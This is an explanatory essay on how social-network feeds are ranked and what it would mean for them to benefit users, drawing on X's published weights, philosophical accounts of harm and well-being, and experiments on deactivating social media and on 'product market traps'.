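# What "beneficial" means for social networks and recommender systems, and whether benefit can be guaranteed

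## Recommender systems and the question of benefit

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually without a search query. Recommender systems choose the posts people see on social networks, the songs and films that streaming services suggest, and many of the products on the front page of an online shop. The resulting list is called a feed. A feed can show the newest posts first, but the large social networks use software that predicts how each user will react to each post and puts the posts with the best predicted reactions at the top.

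Billions of people now get news, entertainment and each other's opinions through social networks and recommender systems. Engineers, companies and legislators all want these systems to be beneficial, but they disagree about what that means. Some think a beneficial feed gives people what they choose, while others judge a feed by its longer-run effects on people's lives or on how well a public informs and governs itself. Experiments can settle the part of this disagreement that concerns what feeds do to people. The rest concerns what is worth having, and it already arises in the calculations that rank one post above another.

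### How a feed is made

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest network to use as an example because it is the only major one to publish parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Researchers found that the release of early 2026 contained too little to show how X works. A much larger release in August 2026 included the relative weights of the ranking signals. X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

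X (2026) describes how its software chooses posts in the notes published with its May release. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow that a retrieval model matches to the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mark it "not interested", block the author or report it. Engagement means recorded behaviour of this kind, together with clicks and viewing time. The software multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, reports that the software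 handles a few thousand candidates, makes about sixty predictions for each, selects 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a final visibility check removes some posts.

In symbols, the score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

$$S(u,p) = \sum_i w_i \, P(a_i \mid u, p)$$

where $P(a_i \mid u, p)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a_i$ on seeing the post, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. The score is the system's ranking objective, the quantity that the ordering makes as large as possible.

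Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists X's August weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing the post through a copied link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. Each weight multiplies the probability that a given viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so on a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Because the weights compensate for how rare each action is as well as reflecting how much it matters, X's priorities can't be read directly from the list.

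### Two posts in two orders

Suppose two posts are competing for the top of one user's feed, one explaining a change to the local bus timetable and the other taunting cyclists. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity only likes, replies and "not interested" responses count. The weights for a like (0.5) and for "not interested" (−43.2) are X's own from August. The weight for a reply is 5, X's own value, in one case and 1 in the other.

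| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus timetable | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0568 | 0.0168 |
| Taunt | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.1404 | −0.0596 |

With a reply weight of 5, the taunt scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 − 43.2 × 0.003 = 0.1404 and ranks first. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.9, so with a weight of 1 the timetable ranks first. An engineer could also put the timetable first by keeping the reply weight at 5 and raising the penalty for "not interested" from 43.2 to above 85.

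The predictions are identical in both cases. Better data about this user would make the three probabilities more accurate, but it could not determine whether the reply weight should be above or below 2.9. Somebody has to decide how much a reply is worth relative to a like or a complaint, and that decision is a judgment about which post is better for the feed to show.

There are several ways to try to avoid taking such a position, but none quite works. One is to rely on a learned model. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, so that the neural network does "all the heavy lifting". The network does make the predictions, but the weights applied to those predictions are still constants in a configuration file. Another way is to test many sets of weights on real users and keep the best, but this requires a measure of which is best. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who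 owns X, announced models that better predict how long a user will look at a post and find posts that people read to the end. The announcement included a chart of the seconds per day that users spend on X. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can. Sorting by date also takes a position, because it favours whoever posts most often.

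Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, doubt that a feed can merely avoid harm and otherwise stay neutral. A news recommender that never promotes false information still has to rank thousands of true stories, and the ban on falsehood doesn't determine how. Their argument holds for any system that optimises, because it needs an objective before it can run, so its designers build in a view of what is good even if they don't state it.

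Some of the choices written into ranking code are quite specific. X's August code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* describes a more commercial choice: the code Twitter released in 2023 could quadruple the score of a paying subscriber's post among that person's followers. Platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes, and Facebook's 2018 ranking change was one such adjustment. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a weak source because it is one user's reading of the public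 code, counts four changes to X's "not interested" weight in the months after August 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72.

### Two meanings of "loss"

The word "loss" has two meanings in discussions of benefit. In the ordinary sense, a loss is a harm to someone, such as poor sleep, a false belief about a medicine, or the loss of income that depended on visibility on the platform. In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that scores a model's errors, and training adjusts the model to reduce that score.

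A common loss function for yes-or-no outcomes is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post. If she likes it, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If she doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Averaged over many posts, the loss is low when the predictions match what users do, whether or not what they do is good for them.

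A recommender system can therefore have a very small prediction loss and still cause people serious harm. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a user whose activity suggests she has an eating disorder. They ask whether a platform may, or even must, withhold the dieting videos she is looking for if research shows that they lead to bad outcomes for people like her. An excellent model would confidently predict that she will watch the videos, but its accuracy doesn't help decide whether the platform should show them.

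One remedy is to give the harm a negative weight in the ranking objective, and the weights on reports and blocks are a rough attempt at this. But a platform can only predict what it records. It records taps and time spent, and has to guess the rest from these, so it uses engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a test of how well X's algorithmic feed matches its users' values. The researchers surveyed 715 users of X on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored posts from two of each user's feeds against the answers, one with posts from accounts the user followed and the other selected by X's algorithm. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to get into the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. The researchers attribute this to people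 engaging more with what they disagree with and to the particular weight the algorithm puts on replies. Ziv Epstein, the paper's first author, told 404 Media in *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) that the algorithm does not treat all types of engagement equally.

The finding is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they value, but it is weaker evidence of harm. A feed that matches a user's values might be pleasant and still leave them worse informed, and Epstein concedes that re-ranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo a user's tastes.

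### Why a lift is easier

Many machines optimise something without causing disagreement about what is good. A lift exists to carry people between floors without hurting them. The tenant, the owner and the safety inspector would describe that purpose in much the same way, and any of them could tell immediately if the lift failed at it. Designing its controller still involves a value judgement, because minimising the average wait may leave someone on the top floor waiting a long time, while minimising the longest wait makes most journeys a little slower. But only seconds are at stake, the people affected are in the building, and the lift doesn't change which floor they want to go to.

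A social network's stakeholders are all those it affects, and it is hard to list them completely. Stray and colleagues include users, content producers, the platform and people who don't use it at all. Their interests conflict in ordinary cases. X's code can lift a post from a small account to around the fifteenth place in a feed, which helps that account, displaces another account's post, and gives the reader a post that the model scored lower. The scoring formula leaves out non-users altogether, because every probability in it concerns the viewer. If a false rumour spreads about someone who has no account, the score includes no term for the effect on her.

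Users also affect one another, much more than passengers in a lift do. When one person posts an angry reply, someone else gets a notification. Most recommenders also find patterns across users, so what one person does shapes what similar people see. The good or harm a feed does to one user therefore depends partly on everyone else's feed.

Long-term benefit is also harder to measure than immediate reactions. A platform can record a like within seconds of a post, but it may never find out whether a reader is better informed a year later. Stray and colleagues observe that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes even where the business depends on them, as when a subscription service needs to keep its customers. Entertaining posts may satisfy a user tonight while informative ones do more for her over the years, and a system that learns from tonight's taps will measure only the first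 effect.

The hardest difference is that a recommender system alters the behaviour it measures. People can react only to what the feed shows them, and their reactions become the data for the next round of predictions. If replies raise a post's score, some authors will also start writing posts to attract replies, which makes a reply weaker evidence that anyone valued the post. X seems to have met this problem. By Mick's reading, the company added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a rule that predicted replies add nothing to such posts' scores, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was switched on. The recommender's effects are hard to separate from what people would have done anyway, partly because people create, read and share across several platforms at once.

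Suppose X's engineers cut the reply weight from 5 to 1. Whether the change was beneficial depends on what the new feed is compared with. It could be better than last week's feed but worse than a feed in date order or an evening without the app. The answer also depends on who is supposed to benefit and in what sense. What a reader taps on, what she says she wants and what makes her life go better may each call for a different feed. Hardly any change leaves everyone better off. If a million readers are slightly less irritated and a few hundred authors lose most of their audience, judging the change requires either a rule for adding up those effects or an explanation of why nobody should add them. Someone also has to make the judgment. The company, its users, a regulator or a panel of citizens could do so, but the company does it by default when it edits X's weights.

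## Beneficial compared with what

Suppose again that X's engineers cut the reply weight from 5 to 1. The simplest way to decide whether this benefits a user is to ask whether her life goes better with the new feed than it would have gone with the old one. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. An event benefits a person if she is better off than she would have been without it, and harms her if she is worse off. If $w$ stands for her well-being, meaning how well her life goes for her, the value of an event $e$ to her is

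$$V(e) = w(\text{with } e) - w(\text{without } e)$$

A positive value is a benefit and a negative value is a harm. The second term is the baseline, the alternative situation the event is compared with. Nobody can observe both terms for one person, because a user who spent the week with the new feed didn't also spend it with the old one. Researchers instead randomly assign people to two groups and compare the averages.

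Under this account, platforms get no credit or blame for what would have happened anyway. But it gives strange results in two situations common on social networks.

### The same rumour on two platforms

One morning, a platform shows a user a false story claiming that a common medicine is dangerous. She believes it and stops taking the medicine, and her well-being falls from 10 to 7. If the platform hadn't shown her the story, she would have read it that evening on a second platform and stopped anyway. Her well-being is 7 either way, so on the counterfactual account the first platform did not harm her. On the same account, the second platform did not harm her either, because she already believed the story by evening, so neither platform harmed her even though she lost 3 points.

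Philosophers call this preemption: one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a starker case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them. A defender of the account can reply that the two platforms harmed the reader jointly, since she would have kept taking the medicine if neither had shown the story. For some purposes, the original answer is right. A regulator considering whether to make only the first platform remove the story should know that this reader would gain nothing. But the answer works badly for assigning blame, because each platform can excuse itself by pointing at the other.

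Now suppose the platform's fact-checkers know the story is false, but the platform shows it without a warning label. With a label, the reader would have kept taking the medicine. On the counterfactual account, the failure to warn harms her by 3 points, which sounds right. But a rival company could have bought an advertisement correcting the story, and a stranger who knew the truth could have written to her. By not doing so, each also left her 3 points worse off than she would have been. The account therefore implies that failing to help someone harms her, unless we add a condition about what each party owed her.

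Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who thinks the counterexamples to the comparative account "seem fatal" and that no rival account has become widely accepted. Bradley calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. Researchers who study feeds can follow this advice fairly easily. An auditor can report that readers were 3 points worse off with the unlabelled story than with the labelled one, without calling the difference a harm. Lawmakers have less freedom to avoid the word. The proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, which is one reason Beckers and colleagues think the word needs a formal definition.

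### Two formal definitions

Beckers and colleagues start their definition with a better test of causation. The ordinary test changes the suspected cause and checks whether the outcome changes. In the medicine example, if we remove the story from the first platform, the reader learns it from the second and still stops taking the medicine, so the outcome stays the same. The better test also allows us to hold other facts as they actually were. The reader did not learn the story from the second platform. If we keep that fixed and remove the story from the first platform, she goes on taking the medicine. The first platform therefore caused her to stop, even though she would have stopped anyway.

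The other ingredient is a default utility, the level of well-being used as the standard in a given case. An event harms a person if it causes her to end up below that level. If the default for our reader is 10, the first platform harmed her. The same test applies to the missing label. If readers are entitled to expect a platform to pass on what its fact-checkers know, the default is 10 and the platform harmed her by staying silent. If they are entitled only to a feed without such help, the default is 7 and it did not harm her. The default can vary with context, so it could be 10 for the platform and 7 for the stranger.

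Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default, and regard this as a feature of the definition. They describe a hospital whose software misses an operable tumour. The patient's family compares his death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital answers that the software is more accurate than humans overall, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes the same policy could have produced. A platform could use the same argument to defend a ranking change that helps most users and hurts a few.

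In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm and benefit against a default action instead of a default level of utility. Harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, and benefit is how much worse off they would have been. They object to using a default utility because an action can cause someone to fall below it without being anything we would want to call a harm.

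The same choice can count as a harm under one definition and a benefit under the other. Suppose a lonely user's well-being is 3 with no feed, 5 with the feed she gets and 6 with another feed the platform could have given her. If the default utility is 10, the platform's choice harmed her under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, because it caused her well-being to be 5 rather than 6, and 5 is below the default. If the default action is to offer no feed, the same choice benefited her by 2 under the definition of Richens and colleagues. Both definitions make the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the default utility or action.

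### Four baselines for a feed

People who argue about feeds mostly use four baselines, often without naming them.

| Baseline | Question | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in date order | Does ranking improve on showing the newest posts first? | The platform and the accounts she follows |
| Another ranking | Would different weights serve her better? | The platform and the use of ranking |
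| No account | Is she better off as a member, given that others are members? | Everyone else's use |
| No platform | Is she better off because the platform exists? | Only what doesn't depend on the platform |

An audit of Twitter's ranking compared it with date order, but most experiments that change what a feed promotes compare one ranking with another. A company does the same when it tests new ranking weights against last week's. Its test can identify the better ranking even if both keep users awake at night, but it can't show whether those users would sleep better without the app. Someone who would delete the app to sleep better might still prefer ranked posts to date order while she has it.

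The effect of a change also depends on how many people it reaches. If one user switches to date order, she still sees posts written to do well in the ranked feed, but in a different order. If everyone switches, authors have a reason to post more often and less reason to provoke replies. An experiment on a small share of users therefore estimates the effect of changing their feeds while everyone else's stays the same. Similarly, quitting a network on one's own is quite different from quitting together with all one's friends.

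### What happens when one person leaves

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay some users to switch off their accounts and compare them with users who keep theirs. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Of 1.9 million users who saw the recruitment advertisements, 2,897 entered the randomised experiment. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported higher well-being and were less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Many still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

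A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest were the control group and got $25 for staying off for the first week only. Both groups therefore deactivated their accounts, and differed only in how long they stayed off and how much they earned.

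At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested.

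These effects are small. On a normal curve, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. In a review of 419 trials, the average psychological intervention had an effect of 0.27. Some groups may benefit more than the average user. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 after leaving Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

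The experiment also produced unusually good evidence of what people do in the "no account" baseline, because some participants let the researchers record which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only about 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The experiment therefore largely compared using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, so we can't tell from its results whether people would be happier if they used their phones less.

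Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and Allcott and colleagues warn against generalising far beyond the participants. They also note that the effects could differ if many users left at once.

### Why people want money to leave

People want a lot of money to give up social media, which is puzzling given that those who give it up feel slightly better. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users wanted $47. In the 2018 experiment, the median user had valued Facebook at $100.

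One reason is that an account provides things a question about mood doesn't cover. A student may want $55 because she would miss the news, the jokes or the customers for her small business. The people who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about current events afterwards. It can be sensible to accept a slightly worse mood in return for being better informed.

People may also misjudge what they would lose. The participants who deactivated Facebook in 2018 valued it less afterwards, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much users gain from it. Habit could also lead to overstated gains. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it, a third mentioned addiction or self-control.

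The high prices and the better moods also come partly from different people. The 2020 experiment included only users willing to leave for $25 a week, so it provides no evidence about how leaving would have affected the mood of users who wanted $100.

Finally, how much someone loses by leaving a social network depends on whether other people leave too. A student who gives up Instagram while her friends keep it may miss invitations and conversations, and she will want compensation for that as well as for the loss of the app.

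### When everyone leaves together

Suppose a user's well-being is 2 if everyone is on the network, −6 if she alone leaves, and 3 if everyone leaves. Membership is worth 2 − (−6) = 8 to her if the baseline is "no account", but 2 − 3 = −1 if the baseline is "no platform". She would have to be paid at least 8 to leave by herself, yet she would pay up to 1 for everyone to leave.

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference. Her decision to stay shows that she prefers staying (2) to leaving alone (−6). It can't show whether she prefers staying to having everyone leave (3), because she can't make everyone else leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call her situation a product market trap, because she chooses to use a product that she would prefer didn't exist. This can happen even if she is perfectly rational and has excellent self-control.

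The example also shows a problem with measuring benefit against having no account. If the company makes life harder for people without accounts, so that leaving alone takes her to −10 instead of −6, membership becomes worth 12 to her. The measured benefit has risen by half, but nobody is better off. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

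To find out whether real users are in such a trap, they first measured the price of leaving alone. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and taking a sum of money. A computer then drew an offer at random, and a student whose price was below it could get the full offer for deactivating. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more couldn't raise the offer and could lose them a deal they would have liked. The researchers then asked for the price of leaving when all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked each student whether she would prefer that all participants, including her, deactivate or that all stay, and how much money she would give up to get the outcome she preferred.

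| Situation | 371 TikTok users | 235 Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves after others have also had an offer to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. Users were split in a way the averages don't show, especially on Instagram, where the median user would have wanted about $10 to accept a joint exit. Students without TikTok accounts would pay $65 on average for the others to leave, more than users would. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief based on the study, reports an average of $43 for TikTok users and non-users together.

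These figures have the same structure as the invented example. If we count everyone leaving together as zero, the average TikTok user is at −$24 when everyone is on the app and would be at −$79 after leaving alone, which is $55 worse. For Instagram, the figures are −$6 and −$53.

The middle row shows that even with far fewer of her fellow students on TikTok, the average user would still want $39 to leave, so she would rather be one of the few who stay. If everyone agreed to quit, each would be tempted to come back. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking an agreement that would leave them all better off. They suspect that helping users coordinate an exit would not be enough to end the trap.

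A trap can also form without any fear of missing out, if a new service weakens the one it replaces. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model a chatbot that competes with a forum where people answer each other's questions. They call the chatbot's training schedule socially beneficial if users' total welfare is at least as high as with the forum alone. In one of their examples, everyone starts by using the chatbot, which gives each user 3 units of welfare in the first round, against 1 from a busy forum. The chatbot's answers lose half their value each round unless the company retrains it, and the forum has too few users to be much help. Total welfare is higher with the chatbot for the first six rounds and lower after that. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that whether the chatbot counts as beneficial can depend on how long the comparison runs as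 well as on the baseline.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that traps help explain how people can value social media highly while it makes them worse off. This explanation fits evidence about whole communities, such as an earlier study which found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. It fits the deactivation experiments less well, because each person left while most of their friends stayed. Anyone who suffered badly from being left out should have felt worse, but on average people felt slightly better. Questions about happiness and anxiety may miss much of the harm of being left out, or people may expect being left out to be worse than it is, a possibility that Bursztyn and colleagues also raise.

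### Doubts about the joint exit

No joint exit took place. The researchers had told students that they would carry it out at a university only if they recruited more than two-thirds of its students, and they never recruited that many. Participants in the Instagram part put the chance of success at 45% on average, so many of them took the offer seriously, though the researchers admit that their instructions came close to deception. Each student also had only a tiny chance of being the one whose choice would decide for everyone. The answers therefore fall somewhere between a real transaction and an opinion survey.

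The sample is another weakness. Only 57% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. Leaving out those who refused therefore makes the trap look more common than it is, but does not fully explain it. All the participants were students, most were women, and they answered during the summer break, when they had fewer chances to meet in person.

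Some students may simply dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps. Students valued these less when the question was about everyone giving them up, which suggests that some of the fall reflects a general attitude. But the value stayed well above zero and fell by less than Instagram's did. In a separate survey, 44% of people who owned luxury brands said they would prefer a world without them. The researchers take this as a sign that traps exist in other markets. A sceptic could answer that these owners did not have to give anything up when they said so.

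The answers also depend on the size of the imagined exit, and the level of support for one kind of exit doesn't reliably predict the level for another. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for a four-week exit at their university, but only 33% preferred a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for the local exit, while 57% preferred a world without Instagram. The answers weren't random, since students who would pay for the local exit were much more likely to prefer a world without the app.

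Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their figures understate the trap, because many users would have stayed on the app even after a campus-wide exit. A more complete exit might be worth more to the students, but it might also be worth less. A student who gives up TikTok for four weeks can catch up with her favourite performers afterwards, which she couldn't do if TikTok closed for good.

People asked to imagine a world without TikTok also have to guess what would replace it. When individuals left Instagram in 2020, other apps took up all the time they had spent on it. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a better rival app explains their results, and cite research suggesting that people who stop using one social network mostly turn to offline or other online activities. But some students may picture evenings with friends while others picture everyone moving to another video app, and the survey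 combines their answers even though they are comparing TikTok with different things.

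## What is good for a user

Comparing a user's life with and without a feed requires some idea of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers' answers mostly fall into three families. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

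In much of ordinary life, it matters little which theory of well-being is right, because people want health and friends and enjoy having them. It matters more for feeds, because a feed can supply hours of mild pleasure that the user never wanted, or give her exactly what she asked for and leave her worse off in every other way.

### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

A hedonist would design a feed to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain in a user's whole life, including the hours when she isn't using it. A video she enjoys at one in the morning may reduce her pleasure the next day by more than it gave her that night. Taps and viewing time are poor measures of that balance, so the platform would have to ask people how they feel, as the deactivation experiments did.

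The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that simulates a life full of pleasures. He thought such a life would lack something, however good it felt. A social network could create a similar situation on a smaller scale. Suppose a woman posts her poems online and gets thousands of admiring comments every day, all written, without her knowledge, by bots that the platform runs. If only pleasure counts, her life goes as well as it would with real readers. A hedonist can answer that such secrets usually come out and cause pain, but that doesn't explain what is wrong if she never finds out.

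A desire theorist can easily explain this by saying that she wanted readers and didn't get any. On this theory, the feed should satisfy as many of a user's desires as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Of the three theories, this is the closest to how platforms already work, since they can easily gather evidence of what people want from what they do.

But people sometimes want things that are bad for them. The user whose activity suggests an eating disorder wants dieting videos, and a feed that supplies them satisfies her desire. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that such "laundered" preferences rely on value judgments from outside the theory. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which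 states of mind disqualify a choice. The user may know every relevant fact about starvation and still want the videos. To exclude her desire, the theorist has to say that it comes from an illness, which requires some view of what makes a desire healthy.

An objective list theorist can say directly that the videos are bad for her because they damage her health. He would have the feed promote whatever is on the list, perhaps by favouring posts that lead to true beliefs, time with friends and enough sleep. But these things may mean nothing to the person they are supposed to benefit. Suppose a man uses a feed only to look at pictures of trains, and the platform replaces half of them with foreign news and invitations to local clubs. A year later he knows more and has met more people, but the news and the clubs bore him and he misses the trains. It seems odd to say that his life is going better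 when he cares about none of the improvements. The items on the list also need weights. If the news informs him but disturbs his sleep, somebody has to decide how to weigh true beliefs against sleep, which is as much a value judgment as setting X's reply weight.

### From engagement to benefit

Platforms can't observe most of what these theories care about. The case for ranking by engagement is that they don't need to, because behaviour is a good enough guide:

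1. People choose what they want.
2. Getting what they want is good for them.
3. So a feed that gives people more of what they choose is good for them.

This is an argument from revealed preference. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Behaviour has an advantage because people can say they want something without acting on it. A user may answer in a survey that she wants documentaries because she would like to be the sort of person who watches them, but enjoy videos of furniture restoration more. A feed that followed her answers would give her a worse evening. Relying on behaviour also seems to spare the company from deciding what is good for her.

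Edelman and colleagues object that behaviour reflects other influences as well as people's values, such as addiction, social pressure and passing fads. When someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her behaviour looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. A platform that sees only her behaviour can't tell whether it is serving her desire, her family's, or neither.

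### The user who can't stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this objection mathematically. Their first example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

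In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and she sees a series of posts or videos. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self, but she gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability $q$. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her, and she still gives up $W$ for each one.

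A session therefore has two parts. She is interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and she loses $W$ on each. Her expected gain $S$ and the expected length of the session $T$ are

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected gain is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

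Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. As an invented example, suppose each item is worth 2 to her while she is interested, her time is worth 1 per item, and $q$ is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the platform raises $p$ and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness | Items per session | Gain to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
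| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the user's gain falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a gain of exactly zero. Each increase up to that level makes her sessions longer, but any further increase makes her quit abruptly. This fits the familiar case of a heavy user who announces that she is deleting her account.

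Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If moreishness is zero and the platform finds content that holds her interest for longer, so that $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, her sessions again grow from 10 items to 20, but this time her gain doubles too. A company that sees only session length can't tell a user who gains 20 from one who gains nothing, even if it tests two versions of the feed against each other. An outsider who wrote a browser plugin to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would have the same problem.

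Moreishness can also be good for the user, because content that grips people is often better content. Suppose the value of each item rises with moreishness, from 2 to as much as 2.4. The user's gain then rises from 10 to 11 as moreishness goes from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero at a moreishness of about 0.93, when she is looking at nearly 24 items per session. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her gain only up to a moreishness of 0.5.

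The platform in the model tries to make its users happy and does not seek profit. It fails because it misreads their behaviour, so removing advertising would not by itself solve the problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove only that time spent on a platform can be a poor measure of its value to the user, not that it is one on any actual platform. Their model also leaves out habits that build up over months. More importantly, they assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That is often plausible, but a user may regret an evening of silly videos because she feels she ought to have been working, and the evening may still have been good for her. They also assume that the reflective self decides when to open the app, which is doubtful for anyone who picks up her phone without thinking. This matters because one proposed remedy would judge a feed by whether people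 come back to it, on the theory that returning is a more considered choice than scrolling on.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect that real feeds favour the impulsive self. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn the quick reactions best, even if nobody intends it to. This is a theoretical argument, and testing it requires asking people about the posts they actually see.

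### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, and mixed the two sets in random order. For each tweet, they asked what emotions the author expressed, how it made the participant feel, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked about hostility and about how the participant felt towards each political side after reading the tweet.

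The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation of each measure among the newest tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
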